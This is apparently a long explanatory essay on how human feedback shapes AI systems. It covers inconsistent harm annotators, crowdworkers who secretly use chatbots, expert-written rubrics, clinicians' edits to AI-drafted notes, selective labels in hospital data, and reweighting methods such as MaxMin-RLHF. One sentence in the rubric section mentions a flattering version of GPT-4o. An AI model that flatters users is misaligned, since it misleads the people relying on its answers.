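The second dataset, PluriHarms, is better suited to testing the effect of wording. Its annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 100 annotators' ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts. In three of the pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. For those three pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a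 nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful. Annotators rated the milder one higher by more than 15 points in 8% of comparisons. These rates may not apply to other material, because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse. The reactor example may also reflect a lack of knowledge, since "Maximise power output" sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know what the boron is for.

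Annotators can each rate consistently and still interpret the same instruction differently. One may think "helpful" means informative, while another thinks it means emotionally supportive. A developer who checks only whether each annotator is consistent won't discover this difference. Clarifying the instructions or interviewing annotators would be more useful than removing anyone.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators remove careful ones?

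Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points.

The measure of consistency in this analysis did not use repeated ratings. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the person's ratings chosen at random}}$$

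A low ratio means a person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, but prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are.

Suppose two annotators each have an overall variance of 900, and each rates five prompts about child harm. The first gives 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, so the ratio of the variance on these prompts to the overall variance is about 0.02. The second thinks some prompts are innocent questions from parents and gives 10, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the ratio is above 1. The second annotator would be removed, but may have read more carefully and might give the same ratings next month.

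The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly every prompt on a dangerous theme close to 100 will appear consistent on that theme simply because their ratings vary little, which could explain part of the difference. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

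The changed verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent ones changed it on 11. The 18.6% matches the first count if the analysis covered about 91 prompts, or both counts together if it covered about 150. Some verdicts are so close that a different panel can change them, whether or not its members are consistent.

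Asking people to rate the same item twice is a fairer test, but it can still penalise honest uncertainty. Someone with a weak preference might choose answer A over B 75% of the time. The chance of making the same choice twice is

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

compared with 0.5 for someone who guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator. On 20 such items, the undecided person would agree with their earlier choice 12.5 times on average and the guesser 10 times, with a typical variation of about two either way. The test often couldn't tell them apart, although the undecided person's choices contain useful information.

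Removing annotators is therefore safest when they contradict themselves on easy items, such as answers that just repeat the question. For difficult items, a developer can give inconsistent ratings less weight or let people say they are unsure, as Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by these measures improves a reward model. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item task would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

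They also found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it. A vendor therefore couldn't solve the problem by recruiting people with different traits.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator with too little time can also give the task to a chatbot. Dismissals for this seem common at OpenAI's contractors, where a single project can involve more than 10,000 people. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), which summarises a 404 Media investigation, quotes one contractor as saying that people lose their jobs over it "all the time".

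Dismissals cover only the people caught using chatbots. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model to summarise a text when they had no instructions about using one. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the temptation to use them is probably stronger now. Using one to compare two answers also leaves much less evidence than using one to write a summary.

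Even a minority can change the result, because people who ask the same chatbot will tend to make the same choice. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A, but a chatbot always picks it. If a share $c$ of annotators copy the chatbot, A wins

$$0.4(1-c) + c = 0.4 + 0.6c$$

of the comparisons. A takes the lead once more than one annotator in six is copying, and at 30% it wins 58% of the time. The developer would believe that most people prefer A, and might use the result to check or correct a model that shares the chatbot's biases.

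Annotators who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. OpenAI's contractors tell reviewers not to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Tech Times UK reports that reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and unusually fast work, and that they must not tell annotators what raised suspicion. This secrecy makes cheating harder to hide, but an honest annotator who works fast and has a polished style may lose the job without learning why.

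Time limits can also push skilled workers to use chatbots. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature, including a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model would fail to answer. After her target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer. The resulting request may have reflected the chatbots' descriptions of their own weaknesses more than her experience of retail.

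### When professionals write the rubric

The retail expert belongs to a newer and better-paid part of the workforce. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a worker in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents per task, while Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates for some professionals had reached $150 an hour or more by October 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a vendor that recruits such people, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day for each contractor.

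Many of these contractors write rubrics, a task that *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) compares to designing the bar exam for lawyers. On some projects Dzieza describes, one person writes a difficult request and a detailed checklist for judging the answer. Others then review the checklist, use it to grade answers or write an ideal answer that satisfies it.

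A good rubric avoids several of the problems with quick comparisons. Annotators are less likely to be swayed by tone and length when the question is "Does the answer give the correct maximum dose?" than when it is "Which answer is better?" A rubric also gives everyone the same definition of a helpful answer. An expert may also notice an error that most users would miss.

But higher pay doesn't remove the time pressure. Workers told Dzieza that as projects went on, demands rose, time limits got shorter and pay fell, and some worked unpaid to keep up. A hurried mistake can also do more damage in a rubric than in one of thousands of comparisons, because a criterion that a tired expert forgets will be missing every time a model uses that rubric to grade an answer.

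Experts can also leave things out because they don't think of them. A typical rubric adds up points for the criteria an answer meets, so qualities it doesn't list have no effect on the score. Suppose a doctor's rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives ten points for advising the person to call an ambulance, five for listing warning signs and four for explaining possible causes. An answer that says only "Call an ambulance now" gets ten points. One that explains the causes, lists the warning signs and mentions the ambulance in its last paragraph gets 19. The doctor will read to the end, but a frightened person may not. Unless the rubric takes points off for length or for putting the urgent advice last, it rewards longer answers just as hurried annotators do.

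The choice of tasks can widen the gap between experts and users. Developers often want rubrics for requests their models can't yet handle, so experts spend their time looking for difficult cases. Someone who asks a simple question and wants a clear answer may benefit little from this work.

Patients wouldn't necessarily write better rubrics, since they might ask for reassurance and short words but overlook a dangerous drug interaction. Experts can also notice problems with tone, as OpenAI's testers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. To learn what each group misses, a developer could ask doctors and patients to write criteria for the same conversations and train a separate model on each set of criteria. Other patients could then use the models, and doctors could check whether those patients had understood the advice and could safely follow it.

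## What do systems learn from staff who use them on other people's behalf?

Vendors pay annotators to judge answers, whereas doctors, call-centre agents and benefits caseworkers give feedback in the course of other work, by editing a draft, overriding a recommendation or picking one of two suggested replies. The results affect patients, callers and claimants, who often never see the system and have no way to rate it.

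What a model learns depends on which traces of the worker's job the developer collects.

| What the developer collects | Example | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A doctor orders a blood test | What a worker would do |
| Records | A radiologist grades an X-ray | What a worker would write down |
| Ratings of the tool | A support agent picks the better of two drafts | What a worker would like the tool to offer |

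None of these directly measures how the patient or caller fared. The clearest evidence of the difference comes from medicine, because hospitals often record both what doctors did and what happened to their patients.

### A blood test at four in the morning

Hospital records contain doctors' suspicions as well as patients' measurements. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within a year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and its timing predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and the gap since any previous test. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of those tests.

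Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 am test, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when their counts were abnormal, at 93.0% for abnormally low counts and 91.4% for abnormally high ones. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so an order for a test at that hour was itself a sign that the patient was ill.

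*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from clinicians' actions and almost no measurements. It used billing data from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. A bill shows that a doctor ordered a test for a heart attack, but not what the test found. The table compares models given only basic patient details and the first day's charges with published models given full medical records. Each score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

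| Outcome | First day's charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from only two hospitals. Most of the performance also came from patient and hospital details known on arrival, so doctors' suspicions don't fully explain the scores. Still, a model can get impressive scores without using any test results.

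Predictions like these could help a manager plan how many beds the hospital will need, but they are less useful to the doctor who ordered the tests, and they can mislead. If a doctor tests for a deadly condition and rules it out because the result is normal, a model that has learned from test orders may still rate the patient as high risk. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists tests ordered on suspicion as a source of bias, and its control analyses measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's predictions.

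### Patients nobody tests

Workers' decisions also determine which outcomes a developer can see. As Agniel and colleagues point out, nobody will know that a patient has a high white blood cell count unless a doctor orders the test. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the data contain outcomes only for cases where someone chose to act.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women come to a hospital with chest pain, and 10% of each group are having a heart attack, but doctors test more of the men.

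| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Heart attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Patients tested | 200 | 80 |
| Heart attacks found | 40 | 20 |
| Found, as a share of those tested | 20% | 25% |
| Found, as a share of all patients | 8% | 4% |

If a developer trains only on tested patients, the model will rate women as the higher-risk group. If the developer instead counts untested patients as healthy, the model will rate women's risk at half of men's. Both models are wrong, and the second could lead doctors to test even fewer women.

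If $Y$ means a heart attack and $T$ means a test, the true rate is

$$P(Y) = P(T)\,P(Y \mid T) + P(\text{no } T)\,P(Y \mid \text{no } T)$$

For the women, this is 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.84 × $P(Y \mid \text{no } T)$. The records contain no information about the last probability, so on their own they are compatible with any rate from 4% to 88%.

Inverse-propensity weighting, the correction for missing film ratings, works here only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks grey and sweaty is using information that may not be in the file. Testing a random sample of the patients doctors didn't test would supply the missing data, but it costs money and some tests carry risks. Following untested patients to see who returns with a heart attack would supply some of it.

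A developer who includes only patients with plenty of data will have too many of the sickest in the sample. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those in the fourth class of a standard health scale had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients.

Caseworkers' overrides can leave a similar gap. Suppose a system recommends refusing 100 benefit claims, 30 of which are valid. A caseworker has time to review only 40, chosen at random, and overrides the system on the 12 that are valid. The other 88 refusals stand. If the developer treats all of these as correct, the system appears to have been right 88 times, when it was right only 70 times. Retraining on these data would teach the system that the 18 valid claims the caseworker didn't review were invalid. Those claimants could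 correct the record by appealing, but the people who appeal may differ from those who give up.

### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Even a complete set of labels can measure the wrong thing. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm for allocating health resources. It says the study found that using health costs as a measure may put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs reflect the care people received, which may be less than they needed. If two people are equally ill but one has trouble getting appointments, that person will cost less and the model will rate them as healthier.

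Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model on patients' reports of pain instead of experts' assessments. They studied knee osteoarthritis, in which Black Americans have more pain on average than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Radiologists usually grade these X-rays from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The extra pain came either from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the scale missed.

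The data covered 4,172 patients who had the disease or were at high risk of it. They rated their pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' pain scores, using 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients, and tested it on the remaining 1,295. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had scored, to guide it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Radiologists' judgement therefore contributed to training, but the main target was the patient's pain.

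To find out how much of the gap each measure explained, the researchers fitted

$$\text{pain score} = a + b \times \text{group} + c \times \text{severity}$$

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and "severity" is either the radiologist's grade or the network's prediction. The number $b$ is the gap that remains between patients whose knees are equally bad by that measure. It was 9.7 points with the radiologists' grades and 6.1 with the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the analysis for income and education.

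| Gap in pain scores | Size in points | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and others | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). Much of the pain the standard scale could not explain therefore seems to have had a visible cause in the knee. But the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between individual patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

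The result also depended on whose pain the network learned from. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, so asking patients instead of radiologists helped even then. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, the network explained an average of 4.9 times as much as the grades.

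A neural network can also predict pain from clues that have nothing to do with the knee. In a later study, researchers at Dartmouth Health used X-rays from the same source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, on the same scale, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Such networks may pick up clues such as differences in X-ray equipment. If Black patients were more likely to attend particular clinics, a network that could identify the clinic from an X-ray could explain part of the racial gap without detecting any disease.

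Pierson and colleagues checked for such a shortcut. Their network predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, and they found no sign that it relied on one recruitment site. These checks make it unlikely that the network learned only a shortcut, but a shortcut could still account for some of the 43%. The network trained without Black patients is useful evidence because it couldn't have learned to associate signs of race with Black patients' pain.

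The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. The researchers compared a rule based on severe pain and a high grade from a radiologist with one that replaced the grade with the network's prediction. The grade and the prediction classed the same number of knees as severe. Using the prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement from 11% to 22%. This was a simulation, so it can't show whether the additional operations would have relieved pain.

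Developers usually train on experts' readings partly because they are easier to get. According to slides about the study from the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, while X-rays with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find. For many other purposes the radiologist's reading is the better label, since patients can say how much a knee hurts but not whether a shadow on the image is a tumour.

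### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

Clinicians often edit AI-written notes to suit their own style, as well as to add facts that the model lacked. One writes "y.o." for "year old", and another prefers bullet points to paragraphs. A model trained on all these edits could reproduce one doctor's habits in other doctors' notes.

Such habits are hard to separate from real corrections. Jeong and colleagues had a language model label edits as personal or useful to clinicians in general. Its labels matched the experts' majority view for only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. When the researchers removed the edits labelled personal as well as the unsupported ones, two of the three models they trained gained less in covering what clinicians would include, so some of the edits labelled personal were probably useful corrections.

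A clinician's edit to an AI-drafted note can be accurate and useful to most other clinicians without helping the patient. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians sometimes replaced everyday words with clinical terms, mostly in the parts of a note that explain their reasoning. These substitutions were a small but consistent share of the changes. A colleague may find "myocardial infarction" more precise than "heart attack", but a patient reading the note may not understand it. A model trained on such edits would learn to prefer wording that suits clinicians.

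When clinicians change how much doubt an AI-drafted note expresses, they can be relying on information the model lacks, just as they are when they add laboratory results. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares hedging language in AI drafts and final notes. Suppose a draft says "possible pneumonia" and the doctor deletes "possible" after listening to the patient's chest. A model that learns from this edit may sound certain without an examination to rely on.

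Clinicians' notes also leave things out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that evaluations usually treat the clinician's note as a complete reference. If a patient mentions a symptom and the doctor leaves it out of the note, an AI draft that includes it may get no credit. The paper's method extracts medical concepts from the visit transcript, checks which are missing from the draft and has the model add them. This gives the patient's words some influence even though the patient never rates the note. It could also restore details that the doctor had good reason to omit, such as a passing remark about a cough that cleared up last month.

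Several studies cited in the paper on hedging concern clinicians' workload, burnout and job satisfaction. These outcomes matter, and a less exhausted doctor may listen more carefully. But a tool could improve all three while making errors that only the patient would recognise.

### Ratings from Airbnb's support agents

Customer service offers a more direct example of training on workers' opinions of a tool. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that finds relevant policies and drafts replies for support agents. In a trial, 40 agents gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases while serving customers in the United States. For each case, they compared two drafts, said whether they would use one and why, judged which documents were relevant and listed any the system had missed. Airbnb used this feedback to retrain the models that search for documents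 and write replies.

The retrained system found 70.8% of the relevant documents among its top 75 results, up from 63.4%. Agents preferred its replies in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, but Zhao and colleagues define helpfulness as the likelihood that experts such as support agents would prefer a reply. These preference results therefore measure the workers' satisfaction. The trial did not report customer satisfaction or how long problems took to resolve, which the researchers leave to future work.

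Agents may prefer a draft because it solves the customer's problem, or because it needs little editing and closes the case quickly. In agents' reviews, the share of factually correct replies that followed company policy rose from 85.1% to 88.2%, so the improvement probably went beyond convenience. But a reply can follow a refund policy and still leave the customer unsure what to do next.

Customers could hardly have given some of this feedback. A guest with a cancelled booking doesn't know which internal policy the system failed to find, but the agent has just looked it up. Airbnb had earlier collected agents' judgements separately, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. When agents gave feedback during live work instead, their judgements matched their actual replies better. For comparisons between drafts, agreement rose from 64% to 83%.

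Whether agents adopted a draft was a useful check on their stated preferences. Training on drafts that agents had rated clearly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but the model's citations matched the agents' less well than before. When the researchers kept only preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citations became more accurate than before training. An agent who sends a reply to a customer has a stronger reason to check it than one who is only comparing drafts. The same is true of a programmer who accepts code that other people will use.

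### A tool trained on the best agents' conversations

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool that suggested replies to support agents answering technical questions from small American businesses. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Those agents had more influence on the tool because they were good at the job, unlike heavy users of a chatbot, who gain influence simply by leaving more feedback.

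The study covered 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. Agents got the tool at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare changes in the work of agents who had it with changes among those who did not yet have it. On average, the tool increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. After two months, new agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

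The best agents probably gained little because the tool suggested their own methods to them. It seems to have taught novices habits that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. Some of this lasted without the tool, since agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster during software outages than they did before they had it.

The company and its newer agents gained a good deal, but customers benefited less clearly. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change that was not statistically significant. Satisfaction hardly changed in a survey of randomly selected customers, though customers wrote more politely and asked for a supervisor less often.

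Part of the reason may be that agents' and customers' interests overlapped. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and targets included chats per hour and the share of problems solved. An agent paid only for speed might end chats quickly without solving the problem, and a model trained on those chats could learn to do the same.

The study compares agents with and without the tool, so it can't show how much the extra weight on top performers contributed. A version trained equally on everyone's successful chats might have done nearly as well. In a newer field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI assistance improved interactions with customers but not the resolution of their problems. The assistance also disrupted the work of the best agents.

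Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, with the tool, the best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet these agents came to follow its suggestions more often, as quickly as other agents did, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one.

The developer keeps training the tool on top agents' chats. If those agents mostly repeat its suggestions, it will have fewer original solutions to learn from when new problems appear, which could eventually harm everyone else. The researchers found no such decline during the study, and agents who received later versions benefited about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones. To guard against this, a company could have some of its best agents answer a share of chats without suggestions and use those chats for training.

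## Can feedback be reweighted to represent the people a system serves?

The company behind the support tool gave its best agents' chats extra weight so that everyone else could learn from them. A chatbot company could use weights for the opposite purpose, to stop a few heavy users from outvoting the rest. The weights are fairly easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide whose judgement the weighted total should represent, because that depends on why the company is collecting feedback.

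### What is an annotator's judgement for?

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators can play three roles, which developers often mix up. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement by applying the company's standards to cases its staff have no time to review. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning the company follows their decision because they represent the people affected.

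The table gives Coyne's recommended role for four kinds of question.

| Question | Role | Who should count |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | People who apply the designers' standards well |
| Is this the right dose of a medicine? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
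| Should the chatbot state who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative sample |

The last row is debatable, because who won is a fact and a representative sample could vote to withhold it. Coyne's reason is that deciding whether to answer also raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

The roles also call for different quality checks. OpenAI turned away most applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if annotators extend the researchers' judgement but defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent the public. Coyne warns that a company could present its annotators as independent while keeping control of their answers, and so appear to share responsibility that it still holds.

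When annotators provide evidence about a fact, an expert should usually outweigh a user, and a standard result shows by how much. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and raters make their mistakes independently. A vote from someone who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in favour of their chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$, so the best weight for that vote is

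$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a user who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the pharmacist outweighs seven such users but not eight. In the earlier example of a smoothly written answer with the wrong dose, raters chose correctly only 37% of the time. Their weight would be −0.53, so a vote from one of them is evidence for the other answer. A developer can estimate these probabilities only by testing raters on questions with known answers.

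The pharmacist has no such advantage in judging whether a patient will understand the explanation. Coyne therefore recommends a separate training procedure for each quality, with its own annotators and instructions. Somebody still has to decide how much accuracy, clarity and tone should count in the finished model, and Coyne leaves that open.

Representative samples aren't always the best source of evidence either. People in unusual situations may notice harms that most raters miss. One wheelchair user might spot a dangerous error in travel advice that 99 other people would overlook. When a developer wants to know what harm an answer could do, Coyne thinks a varied group of raters matters more than one that matches the population.

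### Weights for 50 heavy users and 950 light ones

Suppose the company decides that its ratings should represent all its users equally. It can give each rating from group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the feedback}}$$

In the example of 1,000 users, 50 heavy users left 2,000 ratings and 950 light users left 475.

| | Population share | Feedback share | Weight | Weighted ratings |
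|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5% | 80.8% | 0.062 | 124 |
| Light | 95% | 19.2% | 4.95 | 2,351 |

Heavy users prefer answer A 80% of the time and light users 30% of the time, so A's share falls from 70.4% to 32.5%, the figure for all users. To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies each comparison's term in the Bradley-Terry objective by its weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

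The correction makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for these weights is 526, so the company's 2,475 ratings carry only as much information as about 526 equally weighted ones. The margin of error grows from 1.8 to 4.0 percentage points. Nearly all the information comes from the light users. The effective sample size would still be 526 if the heavy users left ten times as many ratings, but it would triple to about 1,576 if every light user left one more.

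Large weights also make the result depend on a few people. One careless rating from a light user now counts as much as 80 ratings from heavy users. The company could compromise by capping that ratio at 10, which would put A's share at 45% and raise the effective sample size to 920. Answer B would still win, but A's share would be 12 points too high.

Facebook's Sparing Sharing proposal also reduced the influence of heavy users. However, the results for power-niche users show that feedback given less weight can be useful to other people.

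### When opinions affect who responds

Population weights assume that people in the same group are equally likely to leave feedback whatever they think. That wasn't true in the earlier film example, where half of the 200 viewers who loved a film rated it but only 5% of the 800 others did. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each rating by its chance of being left:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}} \frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

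Here $N$ is the number of viewers, $r_i$ is 1 if viewer $i$ loved the film and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the chance that viewer $i$ leaves a rating. A rating from someone with a 5% chance counts as 20 viewers. The 100 enthusiastic ratings then represent 200 viewers and the 40 lukewarm ones represent 800, which recovers the true share who loved the film, 20%. The 140 ratings have an effective sample size of only 61.

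Survey statisticians had reweighted responses for decades before Schnabel and co-authors applied the idea to recommender systems in 2016. In their version, each user-item pair has its own chance of producing a rating, and training gives more weight to ratings that were unlikely to appear.

The method depends on knowing those chances. The company's logs don't record what silent viewers thought, so it has to get the 50% and the 5% from another source, such as a survey of randomly chosen viewers. If the company used 25% instead of the correct 50%, its estimate would be 40% instead of 20%. A good survey would directly measure what viewers thought of this film, but the company could apply the response rates it learned to thousands of other films.

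Neither kind of weighting works if silent users have different preferences from similar users who respond. Suppose 475 of the light users left one rating each and the other 475 left none. If the silent half would prefer A 70% of the time, A's true share among all 1,000 users is 51.5%, but the weighted estimate is 32.5%. With no information about the silent users, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 66%. The company would need to ask some of them. A random sample of 100 would estimate the silent half's preference for A to within about nine points, provided that most of the sample replied.

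### Protecting the worst-served group

Even perfect population weights let a majority decide. Some researchers have tried to train models for whichever group they serve worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group and then solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

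At each step, training improves the model for the group with the lowest average reward.

The max-min approach may not protect the people a developer has in mind. In the example of 1,000 users, always giving B matches the preferences of 70% of light users and 20% of heavy users, or 67.5% overall, so heavy users are the worst-served group. Ignoring the penalty term, the max-min solution gives A half the time, which matches 50% of the preferences in each group and lowers the overall match to 50%. The 50 heavy users, who dominated the original ratings, would regain as much influence as the other 950 users combined.

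Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 playing two groups of annotators with different tastes. They gave the algorithm the number of groups but not who belonged to each. It assigned each simulated annotator to the reward model that best predicted their choices, retrained each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeated these steps until the groups stopped changing. After four rounds, it had sorted everyone correctly.

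The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. The ranges cover three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, groups of equal size | 54–56% | 52–54% |
| Standard RLHF, first group ten times as large | 54–56% | 45–46% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 55–58% | 56–60% |

When the second group was outnumbered ten to one, standard training left it worse off than no training. MaxMin helped the second group without hurting the first. But MaxMin seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with the first row, where the second group's gain is two to eight points. The test used 50 prompts, so differences that small could easily be due to chance in any one pair of groups.

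*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested what happens when one group is much smaller. MaxMin served the minority poorly unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data, because a reward model trained on a few people's choices is inaccurate. The paper's alternative uses everyone's data to learn the features of a good answer, and each group's data only to learn how much each feature matters to that group. In one test, the simulated majority wanted short, correct solutions to maths problems, while the minority wanted correct solutions with detailed steps. The table gives the minority's average score, which was 0.415 for a model trained on both groups' true preferences.

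| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small and was slightly harmful at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own. MaxMin also did better with 1% of the data than with 5%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

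MaxMin also requires the developer to choose a common scale for the groups' reward scores, and more data won't remove the need for that choice. Adding ten points to every score from one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, but it could make the other group appear the worst served. The choice of scale therefore affects which group MaxMin prioritizes.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare groups by prediction error instead. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the model's average error on group $g$'s choices, their objective is

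$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\pi)$$

Training keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's error is high. For example, if two groups of equal size have errors of 0.7 and 0.4, a step size of 1 would move their weights from 50–50 to about 57–43.

In tests on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues compared the group-robust method with weighting each group by the inverse of its size. Both methods helped when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size changed nothing, while the group-robust method reduced the worst group's error.

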